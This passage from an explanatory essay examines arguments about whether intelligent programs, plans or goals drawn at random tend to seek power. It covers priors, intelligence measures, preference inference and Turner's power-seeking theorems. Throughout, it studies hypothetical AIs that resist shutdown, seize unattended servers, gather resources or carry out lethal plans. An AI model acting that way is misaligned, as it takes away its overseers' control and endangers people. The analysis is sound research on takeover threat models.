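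The walk does settle down on some smaller sets of machines, for example one in which a particular input string always resets the machine to a fixed state. But someone has to choose the set, and Müller proves that no choice is unique. If a set works, relabelling the outputs of all its machines with any computable permutation, such as swapping every 0 and 1, gives a set that works equally well. Each string then has the weight that some other string had. He compares this to describing a gas in a box by listing either the particles' positions or their velocities first. For an AI agent, a relabelling could swap the record of a system that resists shutdown with that of one that complies.

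Müller concludes that no method can eliminate the dependence on a machine, because every method allows this same freedom to rename things. He proves this for his own method but only argues it for the rest. Someone with independent reasons to prefer one encoding could reject the relabelled versions, but those reasons would then settle a choice that the mathematics was meant to settle.

### When "almost all" becomes "almost none"

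The invariance theorem limits how far a change of machine can move the universal prior. Such a change can multiply or divide the odds by an enormous constant, but it can't turn a share of 100% into zero. No such limit holds in general when programs of the same size get equal weight. Mathematicians have proved cases in which a change of language takes the share of programs that finish from 100% to zero.

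The first of these languages is the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. Its programs, called terms, consist only of variables, function definitions and applications of one term to another. For example, λx.(x x) defines a function that applies its input x to itself. To run a term, one repeatedly finds a place where a function is applied to an input and substitutes the input for the function's variable. A term may contain several such places, and it is strongly normalizing if the computation ends no matter which one is chosen at each step.

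*Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing* (David, Grygiel and colleagues, 2009) measures a term's size by counting its definitions and applications, but not its variables. It considers closed terms, in which every variable belongs to a definition somewhere in the term. As the size grows, the share of closed terms that are strongly normalizing approaches 100%. This happens because variables don't add to the size. A large term can begin with a long chain of definitions and let each variable refer to any of them, and there are so many ways to do this that such terms far outnumber all others. They almost never contain three functions that use their inputs and are not nested inside one another. Any particular closed term, including the standard endless loop (λx.(x x))(λx.(x x)), also appears inside almost none of them.

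Combinatory logic can compute everything that the lambda calculus can, but it has no variables. Its programs combine three built-in symbols with fixed rules:

- K u v becomes u
- S u v w becomes u w (v w)
- I u becomes u

The program S I I (S I I) turns back into itself after a few steps, so it never ends. David and colleagues measure size here by the number of applications. They prove that any given program, including this loop, appears inside almost every large program. The share of strongly normalizing programs therefore goes to zero as size grows.

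The theorem proves that almost every random combinatory program has at least one endless way to run, but not how many would finish if run in a sensible order. For example, K I (S I I (S I I)) contains the loop, but the rule for K discards the loop in one step and leaves I. The program runs forever only if you keep working on the loop instead of applying that rule. Still, the share of programs with an endless way to run is 100% in one language and 0% in the other.

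Combinators and lambda terms can be translated into each other while preserving strong normalization, but the translations change sizes very unevenly. Translating combinators into lambda terms multiplies their size by at most a constant, and the resulting terms make up a vanishing share of all lambda terms. In the other direction, the usual translation turns a term of size n into one of size about 3^n, so a lambda term of size 20 could become a combinatory program of size 3.5 billion. The invariance theorem avoids this growth because its construction adds a fixed interpreter to the unchanged original program.

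Even within the lambda calculus, the result depends on how one measures size. *A natural counting of lambda terms* (Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues, 2015) represents each variable by the number of definitions between it and its own definition. It writes this number as a zero plus one successor symbol for each definition in between, and each of these symbols, including the zero, adds one to the size. The terms λx.λy.y and λx.λy.x both have size 2 under the first measure, but sizes 3 and 4 under this one. A variable separated from its definition by a thousand others adds 1,001 to the size under this measure and nothing under the first.

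With this measure, the share of strongly normalizing terms goes to zero. *Combinatorics of λ-terms* (2016) attributes this to the same cause as in combinatory logic, which is that any fixed term now appears inside almost every large one. The comparison is imperfect because Bendkowski and colleagues count all terms, not only closed ones. But a rule that adds size for distant variables seems no less reasonable than one that doesn't, and David and colleagues had asked which notions of size would preserve their result.

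With Turing machines, a convention about the edge of the tape is enough to change the count. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2006), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, use a tape that starts at a left edge and extends forever to the right. A program is a table whose entry for each combination of state and symbol (0 or 1) gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. When a randomly chosen program enters a state for the first time, it is equally likely to move left or right, because nothing that has happened so far depends on that entry. If there are many states, the machine takes a long time to repeat one, and until then its head moves at random. A random walk that starts at the edge eventually steps over it with probability 1, so almost every program runs off the tape before it halts or repeats a state.

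Whether almost all programs halt then depends on whether running off the tape counts as halting. The share that halts approaches 100% if it counts and zero if it doesn't, even though the machines do exactly the same thing. On a tape with no edge, the proof fails, and Hamkins and Miasnikov leave the question open. They show only that, on any tape, about 13.5% of programs have no halt instruction and so never halt. They admit that they find the result's sensitivity to the model unsatisfactory. They also mention C++, where one can either exclude programs that fail to compile or treat them as programs that do nothing. The choice usually makes no difference, but under the second convention almost every program does nothing.

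These theorems are about whether programs halt, not about motives, and any test of intelligence would discard nearly all the programs they count. Among the programs that pass, the shares might be more or less sensitive to the choice of language. The theorems also weight programs equally in languages where a program can't be padded with symbols that the machine ignores. On the prefix-free machines used in the spare-bits argument, the share of strings that halt approaches Ω, which is strictly between 0 and 1. The reversals therefore refute the general assumption that what most programs do is the same in all equally powerful languages, but they don't show that any two languages differ in whether most programs gather power.

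### Agreement among small machines

Some measurements suggest that simple languages agree more than one would expect from these theorems. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil ran large collections of very small machines and counted how often each short string appeared in the output. In *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), they compared Turing machines with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that repeatedly update based on their neighbours' states. The Turing machines in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) had two states and two symbols.

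Delahaye and Zenil took the part of the tape that each machine's head had visited and cut its contents into overlapping pieces of a fixed length. *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009) gives an example with three-bit pieces. If three machines print 01010, 11111 and 11111, the pieces are 111 six times, 010 twice and 101 once, so their frequencies are 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. The paper also added a third kind of machine, the Post tag system, which deletes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. Delahaye and Zenil tested a random sample of 2,000 of the 50,625 systems of one small type.

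The frequencies in the 2007 experiments, especially those of the most common strings, stayed very stable when Delahaye and Zenil changed the number of steps, the string length, the starting inputs and the sample size. They conjectured, but did not prove, that all systems of equivalent computing power would converge on a single distribution as the samples grew. *Numerical Evaluation of Algorithmic Complexity for Short Strings* (2011) reports more cautiously that reasonable formalisms give results that correlate "at various degrees of confidence". It lists one-way tapes among the variations still to be checked.

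This gives some support to the expectation in the 2018 post that the choice of distribution would make little difference as long as nobody picked a convoluted one. Müller's second machine has a million arbitrary bits built in, so it could not appear in a survey of two-state machines. If simple formalisms agree closely, a person who excludes contrived languages has much less freedom than the invariance theorem allows.

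But two formalisms can correlate without agreeing about probabilities. They can rank all strings in the same order even if one makes the top string slightly more common than the next and the other makes it a hundred times as common. The measurements also concern strings of only a few bits, from machines that could not pass any test of intelligence. If two formalisms disagree about the length of a billion-bit program by one part in a hundred million, they differ by ten bits, which changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

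## Keeping only the intelligent programs and reading their motives

The next step of the argument discards every program that fails a test of intelligence. The effect this filter can have depends on the fraction of the prior's weight that survives it. If that fraction is 2^-b, the filter has a strength of b bits, so keeping half the weight is one bit and keeping a millionth is about 20. In the example with programs A to D, the three survivors had a total weight of 0.4, so the filter had a strength of only 1.3 bits.

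A filter of b bits can raise the probability of a motive by a factor of at most 2^b. The programs that pass and have the motive cannot weigh more than all the programs that have it, so

P(M | F) ≤ P(M) ÷ P(F) = 2^b × P(M)

If power-gathering programs have a prior weight of 2^-100 and the filter has 40 bits, their probability after filtering is at most 2^-60. A filter can make a very rare motive common only if it is strong and favours programs with that motive.

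### What a finite test can select

Suppose we keep only the programs that correctly answer all 1,000 yes-or-no questions on a test, asked in a fixed order. With equal weights over functions, this filter has a strength of exactly 1,000 bits, because each question removes half of the remaining functions. Under the universal prior it can be much weaker. If some 300-bit program answers every question correctly, that program alone has a weight of 2^-300, so the filter's strength is at most 300 bits. Even if the answers follow no pattern, a program can store them in a table and read them out in order. If the read-out routine takes 20 bits, the filter's strength is at most 1,020 bits.

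So under length-based weights, the length of a finite test's answer key limits how much passing the test can raise the probability of any group of programs. If power-gathering programs have a total prior weight of 2^-1,000,000, their probability after a test with 1,000 questions is at most 2^-998,980. *Against Instrumental Convergence* suggests a test of this kind, in which programs must classify a given set of cat pictures. If gathering power takes many more bits than the answer key, the paper's conclusion holds for that test, but few people would call a program intelligent because it had sorted a thousand pictures.

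### A test in every environment

At the other extreme is a test that covers everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, score an agent by the reward it collects across all computable environments. An environment is any computable rule, possibly with an element of chance, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, given everything that has happened so far. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

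Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward for π in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. Rewards are small enough that the total never exceeds 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible here too. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of intelligence. IQ tests reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10, although the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

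By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because it fails in nearly every environment except chess. A far cruder program scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions have worked well after which observations, and picks the best one 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

An example with a playground slide shows why the measure also favours planning. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^-(k+4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle for a reward of 2^-(k+1). An agent that considers only its next reward will keep resting, for a total reward of 1/16. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb and slide repeatedly, for a total of 1/3. Looking further ahead helps in many other environments, and Legg and Hutter expect more flexible and powerful agents to score higher in general.

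Using the score as a filter requires a cutoff, and the filter's strength is how rare programs that score above the cutoff are. Measuring that strength takes two priors, one over environments to compute the scores and one over programs to measure how rare high scores are.

Even this filter does not strictly require planning. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a lookup table can come as close as you like to any score a policy can achieve. Their table copies the first k actions of AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which weights environments by the universal prior and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Later rewards count for less and less, so if k is large enough, acting arbitrarily afterwards barely lowers the table's score. But such tables grow very quickly with k. With two actions and four possible observations,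 a table for 20 steps needs about 370 billion one-bit entries. If shorter programs get more weight, tables this long make up a noticeable share of the programs that pass the filter only if no much shorter program scores as high.

### Rigging the intelligence measure

AIXI gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same universal machine. But Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", and any chosen margin, there is a universal machine that gives the policy a score within that margin of the maximum.

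The construction adds one environment to an ordinary universal prior over environments. The added environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the favoured policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Suppose that ε is 0.01 and that the favoured policy is to do nothing, which has an expected reward of 0.3 under the ordinary prior. After the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the added environment has a probability of about 99%. Doing nothing still has an expected reward of 0.3, but the expected reward of doing anything else is less than 0.01.

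Experience does not correct this belief. While the agent does nothing, the punishing environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so their relative weights never change. An agent that makes predictions without acting can't get stuck like this, because its mistakes show up in the data. For this reason, Solomonoff's method makes only a limited number of extra errors when the machine changes, but no such guarantee exists for AIXI.

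Müller's contrived machine from the previous section needed about a million bits to imitate, but this one needs few. Running the ordinary machine on the rigged one takes only log2(1/ε) extra bits, which is 7 for an ε of 0.01. An interpreter for running the rigged machine on the ordinary one has to describe the favoured policy, and "do nothing" has a short description. Making "do nothing" nearly optimal over a long horizon requires a smaller ε, but halving ε adds just one bit. A rule against machines that are hard to imitate would therefore have to be very strict to exclude this one. Leike and Hutter think the rigged machines should count as unnatural, but point out that requiring short interpreters only moves the choice to the reference machine.

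A more crudely rigged machine shows how this affects the filter. Suppose the machine gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other leads to zero forever. Every policy that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, and every other policy scores below 0.001. If half the prior's weight is on programs that start with the rewarded action, the cutoff "score above 0.5" is a one-bit filter. It admits programs that take the rewarded action and then idle, and it excludes excellent planners that start with the other action. Nobody would choose this machine on purpose, but a high score implies planning ability only on machines that give enough weight to environments where planning increases reward.

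### How rarely a random policy does as well

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed measures of intelligence that refer to the agent's own goal. The simplest version fixes a set of beliefs about the environment and a goal, given as a utility function U that assigns a number to every possible course of events. A policy's score depends on how often a randomly drawn policy would do at least as well by U under those beliefs. If one in a million would, the policy has about 20 bits of intelligence with respect to U. A filter that demands this level of performance keeps one policy in a million, so for a fixed goal the score equals the strength of the filter in bits.

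A fixed goal is of little use for finding out a program's motives. But if the goal can be anything, every policy scores perfectly on some goal, because we can always write a utility function that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the policy does and 0 to everything else. The 2018 post raises this point against people who say that every agent maximises some utility function. It argues that such functions merely encode the agent's decision algorithm and are as complex as the agent itself.

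Kosoy's fuller definition deals with this by deducting the complexity of the goal:

g = −log2 P(a random policy does at least as well by U) − K(U)

A further deduction penalises dogmatic beliefs, meaning those that stray far from a reference prior. Before that deduction, a policy that one random policy in 2^1000 can match, at a goal that takes 200 bits to describe, scores 1000 − 200 = 800. With the made-to-measure utility function, the description of the goal has to contain the whole policy, so the deduction for its length cancels the score.

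Deducting K(U) also keeps the filter strict when any goal is allowed. For a given goal, at most 2^-(K(U)+g) of the policies, by weight, can score g or more. The terms 2^-K(U) add up to at most 1 over all goals, so at most 2^-g of the policies, by weight, can score g or more on at least one goal. Statisticians make a similar correction when they test many hypotheses on the same data.

"Do nothing" cannot score well on this measure in any language where its program is short. An n-bit program has a weight of 2^-n and counts among the programs that do at least as well as itself, so it can score at most n bits.

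The three filters therefore differ in how much they determine about a program's motives in advance. A program can pass a finite test by giving the right answers, and it can score well on Legg and Hutter's measure by earning rewards that come from outside it. Kosoy's measure requires a program to succeed at some goal of its own, so every program that passes pursues a goal competently, though the goal may be narrow.

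### Doing the minimum

*Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that most programs that pass the filter share only the properties it selected for. In its example, a search for minds that can run a paperclip factory will find minds that run one just well enough to pass. One of them may go on to cover the universe with paperclips, but others will run the factory and then shut down, sit in an empty loop, dream of butter or write bad Harry Potter fan fiction. It concludes that random searches are relatively safe, even when the minds they find don't share human values.

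With equal weights over functions, this is almost literally true. If the pass mark on the 1,000-question test is 900, the filter is about 535 bits strong, and about 89% of the functions that pass score exactly 900. On questions outside the test, the functions that pass do no better than chance.

Under length-based weights, most survivors do the simplest thing that passes, which may be more than the minimum. Suppose the pass mark is 900 correct answers out of 1,000, and a 300-bit rule gets all 1,000 right. If a rough 200-bit rule gets 900 right, it outweighs the exact rule by 2^100 to one, and most survivors do only the minimum. If no shorter rule reaches 900, a program can still get that score by using the exact rule and spoiling 100 answers. Specifying which answers to spoil takes about 464 bits, but there are about 2^464 ways to choose them, so together these programs would weigh as much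 as the exact rule if the spoiling needed no code of its own. If that code takes 20 bits, the exact rule outweighs all of them combined by about a million to one.

The same arithmetic applies to what the minds do after the test. A program that shuts down once the factory is running needs a rule for when to stop, and one that writes fan fiction needs much more code. A program that keeps making paperclips the same way needs neither. The post's examples show that some harmless programs pass the test, but several look longer than the program that keeps making paperclips. But repeating a factory routine doesn't take over the universe, and any program that could do so would need many abilities that the factory test never checked.

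### Planning backward from outcomes

The main reply in the comments was that the test selects for more than its author thinks. One commenter argued that anything that picks an outcome and works out which steps lead to it is subject to instrumental convergence, even without a separate utility function. Such a program may find that power gives it more outcomes to choose from, and many of its possible choices then involve acquiring power. The commenter expected most competent programs to plan like this in some form, because a program that can't solve its task with a lookup table learns more from its data by reasoning about causes. The commenter also cited earlier discussions suggesting that consequentialists, programs that choose actions for their results, probably dominate the universal prior.

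The author accepted part of this, writing that the share of random programs that make explicit predictions to reach their goals could be 1% or 99%, "for all I know". But the author argued that understanding consequences implies nothing about behaviour. A paperclip maker can know that destroying the Earth would yield more paperclips, not care about humans, and still not destroy it. The author also allowed that simple maximisers may be the smallest minds able to pass. If they are, weighting programs by length could reverse the post's conclusion.

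Whether it does depends on how fast different kinds of program grow as the test gets broader. Suppose the test contains several kinds of task, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions on each. A table needs 1,000 bits for each kind of task, and a set of special rules needs 300. A general planner needs 5,000 bits for its planning machinery, plus 50 bits for each kind of task to describe what counts as success. These numbers are invented, but any planner that can reuse its machinery will show the same pattern.

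| Kinds of task | Table (bits) | Task rules (bits) | General planner (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 5,050 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| 19 | 19,000 | 5,700 | 5,950 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 21 | 21,000 | 6,300 | 6,050 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

The rules outweigh the planner by 2^250 to one when the test covers 19 kinds of task, but the planner outweighs the rules by the same factor when it covers 21. Both sides of the 2018 dispute could therefore be right about different tests, even if those tests differed only slightly in breadth. The number of questions also matters. With only 100 questions on each kind of task, the table needs just 100 bits per kind and is the shortest of the three until the test covers 100 kinds.

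The table compares single programs. If 2^300 different sets of rules of about the same length all pass, their combined weight could still outweigh the planner at 21 kinds of task. If all functions have equal weight, adding more kinds of task never produces planners.

A planner that wins this comparison may still not gather power. The author's counterexample was a chess program that represents a winning position and searches for ways to reach it. If the search covers only chess moves, it will never find a plan to drug the opponent or prevent its own shutdown. Someone replied that instrumental convergence would still occur within the game, where the program would repeatedly make moves that are useful for many chess plans, and that dangerous programs differ because they model nature instead of a board. The author objected that Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a machine that turns the Earth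 into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem, so if restricting the subject were enough to prevent this, the problem would hardly be interesting.

In both replies, it matters what the program plans about, which again depends on the filter. A program can pass a test made up of board games without the extra bits needed to model computers and people, but such a model would help it pass a test that includes running a company. Even a planner with a full model of the world would seek power only if power were useful for its goal, a question addressed by separate theorems about random goals.

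The participants also disagreed about shutdown. The author thought training would produce a program that resists being switched off if some training episodes reduced the program's reward when it was switched off, and probably wouldn't otherwise. The author's example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system. A version that tried to acquire more computing power would have gained nothing in its simulated games, so training would have discarded it. A critic replied that nobody can guarantee that training leaves such episodes out. The author answered that a program often fails to learn even what its designers want, so resistance learned in one episode might not carry over to others. This disagreement is also about program length, because a general rule such as "stay on, because you can't finish the task otherwise" may be shorter than a list of episodes in which to resist, and the list grows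 as training gets broader.

### Separating goals from mistakes

The last step of the argument is to decide what motives each surviving program has. For some purposes, knowing its behaviour is enough. To find out whether a program copies itself to an unattended server, for example, we can in principle run it and see. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can predict such behaviour from the program's text alone, but whether the program does it is still a definite fact. A motive is supposed to tell us more, such as what the program would do if it got better at reasoning.

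*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behaviour cannot reveal what an agent wants. The paper is about humans, but its mathematics applies to any agent. It splits an agent into a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the agent if p(R) is the agent's policy. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation.

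Suppose that a program faces two situations. When it finds an unattended server, it leaves it alone, and when someone tries to shut it down, it complies. At least three pairs fit:

| How the program chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for leaving the server alone or complying, 0 for seizing it or resisting |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for leaving the server alone or complying, 0 for seizing it or resisting |
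| Follows a fixed list and ignores rewards | 0 for everything |

In the first row, the program is content to stay limited. In the second, it wants to seize the server and resist, but reliably does the opposite. In the third, it wants nothing. If the first two programs reasoned better but kept the same goals, the first would behave as before, but the second would seize the server.

Every reward function fits every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and produces that policy. Someone who wants to help the agent can't play safe either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the helper does, the loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

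A simplicity prior removes the silly continuations of 2, 4, 6, 8 but not the absurd pairs, because they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Applying the planner to the reward function in any fitting pair gives the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Describing any of the pairs in the table takes only the policy and a few extra bits. For example, the reward function in the first row is "1 if this is what the policy would do, otherwise 0".

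The second part of the result applies even to the pair (p, R) that people would consider correct. As with any pair, we can put a minus sign in front of the reward function R and have the planner p reverse the sign before using it. The behaviour is identical and the complexity almost the same, but the agent now wants the exact opposite.

Pairs of almost the same length can still have very different probabilities. If the two sign changes add ten bits in total, the universal prior favours the original pair by about a thousand to one. But that advantage depends on the language. In a language that describes goals as quantities to minimise, the flipped version could be shorter. The theorem assumes a language in which operations like these are short, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it fails in a language that encodes the correct pair as the string "0". Penalising running time as well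 as length does not help, because the planner that ignores rewards takes about as long to run as the policy itself.

They also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they give arguments for this but no proof. A correct account of a human has to specify the exact size of each bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and one person's view can change from one occasion to another, so a particular account contains choices that the behaviour does not determine. This part of the argument is weaker for random programs, because a program that really does consist of a short goal and a short planner may have no long list of biases to describe. The pair people would endorse could then be about as simple as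 the absurd ones, though the sign would still be ambiguous.

### Looking inside, and assuming competence

The argument from random programs has one advantage over an observer of human behaviour in that it starts from the programs themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this can help, using the example of a poker player called Alice. She holds two kings and has a full house, which only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. Her call fits two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have concluded from his confidence that she will.

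We could tell them apart by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A random program has no variable names, and nobody wrote it with a purpose in mind. It may not even have a separate part that holds a goal, and people who argue about scheming disagree about whether such a part would exist.

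Inferring a motive from behaviour requires an assumption about how the agent reasons, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. One common choice is that the agent is noisily rational, meaning that it picks better actions more often than worse ones. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes work by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, who assume that the system usually takes the best action but sometimes acts at random. They combine this assumption with a universal prior on utility functions to infer the probability that an observed system is an agent with a goal rather than "just a device".

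A small example shows how much the inference depends on the assumption. Suppose a program chooses ten times between gathering resources and stopping, and stops nine times. Assume it takes the action it prefers with a probability of 90% each time. The probability of this record is 0.9^9 × 0.1 if the program prefers stopping and 0.1^9 × 0.9 if it prefers gathering resources. The first is about 43 million times as large, which amounts to 25 bits of evidence and easily outweighs a ten-bit quirk of the language. Without the assumption, the same record gives no evidence about the program's preference.

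Assuming a good planner also helps the observer favor a simple goal over the reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does. The simple goal takes only the bits needed to describe it. The other reward function takes more bits because it has to describe the whole policy, including the planning that produced it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting this advantage disappears, because the planner is unknown and the description of every planner-reward pair has to include it.

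Kosoy's measure relies on a similar assumption, since it assigns a program a goal only if the program is unusually good at achieving it. All three pairs in the table then score about zero or less. Every policy does equally well when every outcome has zero value. The reward function that describes the policy takes as many bits to specify as it explains. A program that always acts against its goal does worse at achieving it than nearly every random policy.

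These methods misread any agent whose mistakes are systematic. If a program has a fault that makes it stop whenever it means to gather resources, the calculation with ten choices gives the wrong answer with great confidence. When reading human motives, people can rely on shared judgements about which actions are mistakes, but they have no such judgements about random programs. An intelligence filter can't supply them, because a program that means to gather resources but has this fault behaves the same as one that means to stop, so both get the same score on every behavioural test.

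A program's competence can also be consistent with more than one goal. A program that gathers resources to make paperclips is unusually good at both, and "gather resources" may be the shorter description, so Kosoy's measure could rank gathering resources above making paperclips as the program's goal. Under either goal, we may predict that the program will gather resources, but we would make different predictions about whether it would stop once it had enough for the paperclips.

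## Random plans and random goals

A program's motives are hard to identify, even from its full code. Two variants of the argument avoid this problem. The first concerns what would happen if someone carried out a plan drawn at random. The second concerns what an agent would do if it perfectly pursued a goal drawn at random. Both still require weights, the first for plans and the second for goals.

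### A random plan that works

Rob Bensinger made the argument about plans in April 2023, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He defines a plan as a sequence of actions that pushes the world towards a hard-to-reach state. He imagines drawing one from all the plans anyone could write, weighted by length in any existing formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve something as ambitious as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger thinks pressing a button to carry out this plan would very probably kill everyone. The 2018 post that called most intelligent programs harmless reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar draw.

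Bensinger gives three reasons. Succeeding at such a hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that would also be enough to do many other dangerous things. A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes steps for gathering resources and removing threats. Humans are both a resource and a threat, because our bodies, food, water and air have other uses and we could build a rival AI. Bensinger allows that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks the vast majority are not. He thinks the danger is "in the task itself" rather than in anything special about agents.

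One commenter on LessWrong saw no reason why lethal plans should dominate a distribution that favours short plans. The commenter guessed that Bensinger was counting variations of each plan. If lethal plans are more robust, more of their slightly altered versions still work.

Some invented numbers show what this would require. Suppose the only harmless plan that works takes 1,000 bits and fails if any bit changes. A lethal plan needs another 100 bits to describe how to seize resources, but with those resources it works whatever the values of 300 of its 1,100 bits. It then has 2^300 working versions, each with 2^-100 of the harmless plan's weight, so together they outweigh the harmless plan by 2^200 to one. If the resources free only 50 bits, the harmless plan outweighs them by 2^50 to one. So under length-based weights, seizing resources has to free more bits than it takes to describe. Bensinger's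 second reason makes this plausible, since a plan with plenty of resources can succeed despite many mistakes, but he doesn't estimate either number.

The draw matters for AI only if the plans of real systems resemble randomly drawn ones, and Bensinger argues that they will. He thinks current machine learning is on track to produce systems that are more like randomly sampled plans, in the ways that matter, than like the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. He says developers are building powerful search processes, not human-like minds. He includes systems that learn to imitate people, because a system does not have to be human to model humans, just as it does not have to be a cloud to model clouds.

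A critic objected that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is nothing like picking at random from all the networks that perform well. Someone answered that it does pick at random, but with a different prior. The critic replied that this is true of any training process, so the argument needs specific claims about the prior and how it differs from the prior in human learning. Another participant suggested arguing instead that biology and culture give human plans an unusual distribution, and that the plans of large neural networks will have a very different one. The critic doubted that the difference would be so large, because networks trained on human data pick up some human-like tendencies.

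Another objection was that people could ask an AI that predicts humans how a person would carry out the task, and follow that plan. Bensinger would then have to explain why lethal plans are common among those the AI expects from humans, which are a very different set from all the plans that work.

### Turner's reply

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on power-seeking, rejects the idea that the danger is a fact about the space of plans, independent of how an AI thinks. Reality determines which plans are available and how likely each is to succeed, but the AI's choice among them depends on its goals, habits and methods of search, which Turner calls its psychology. To suppose that an AI draws plans by length until one works is to assume something about its psychology. An AI averse to lying would settle on a different plan from one that hates people, even if both had the same options.

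Suppose that ten equally long plans would work and nine of them are lethal. A chooser that picks at random has a 90% chance of picking a lethal plan, while one that discards lethal plans never picks one. Discarding plans may lower the chance of success. Turner uses the term "alignment tax" for the difference in that chance between an AI that only maximises success and one that also obeys a safety constraint. If the best lethal plan would succeed 60% of the time and the best harmless one 50%, the tax is ten percentage points.

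For a few tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, no harmless plan exists, so the danger comes from the task itself. If harmless plans are easy to find, all the danger comes from whatever chooses the plan. Between these extremes, the world determines how much extra effort a harmless plan takes, but whether an AI would make that effort depends on the AI.

Although Bensinger uses the term "instrumental convergence", Turner also thinks that Bensinger's claim is not about it, because the claim concerns most plans and not most goals. Turner calls the claim "success-conditioned convergence", meaning that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. Either kind of convergence can hold without the other. For example, even if nearly all the plans that work are lethal, the best plan for most goals could be one of the few harmless ones.

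The reply is a little unfair if it suggests that Bensinger hid his assumption, because he names his distribution and gives reasons to expect real systems to resemble it. But those reasons are about machine learning, so the danger can't come from the task alone. Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture, that optimising hard for success will by default produce AIs that choose dangerous plans, largely because such plans are so common. He does not argue that advanced AI will be safe. Counting plans can't settle the conjecture, because it depends on how the optimisation affects the AI that chooses among them.

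### Permuting the rewards

Turner's own theorems are about goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), he and his co-authors represent a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every state of the environment. They model a highly intelligent agent as one that follows an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards counting for less. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example from Atari games, where avoiding virtual death helps an agent both finish the game and satisfy its curiosity.

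The definition of power in state s is

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. R(s) is the reward for the current state, V*(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect from s onwards, and E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

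Suppose that a machine can switch itself off for good, or stay on and then either sort mail or play chess forever. Take any reward function that gives the three outcomes different values, such as 1, 0.5 and 0. There are six ways to distribute these values:

| Off | Sort mail | Play chess | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Switch off |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Switch off |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Stay on |
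| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Stay on |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Stay on |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, whatever the values are, as long as they differ. Averaged over all six, the power of staying on is 5/6, because the machine can choose the better of two outcomes, while the power of being off is 1/2. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of two, it would be best in 99% of the permutations.

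The general theorem applies to two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If relabelling some states turns every option that follows the first action into an option that follows the second, then the second action is optimal for at least as many permutations of the rewards as the first. In the example, relabelling "off" as "sort mail" turns the machine's only option after switching off into one of its two options after staying on.

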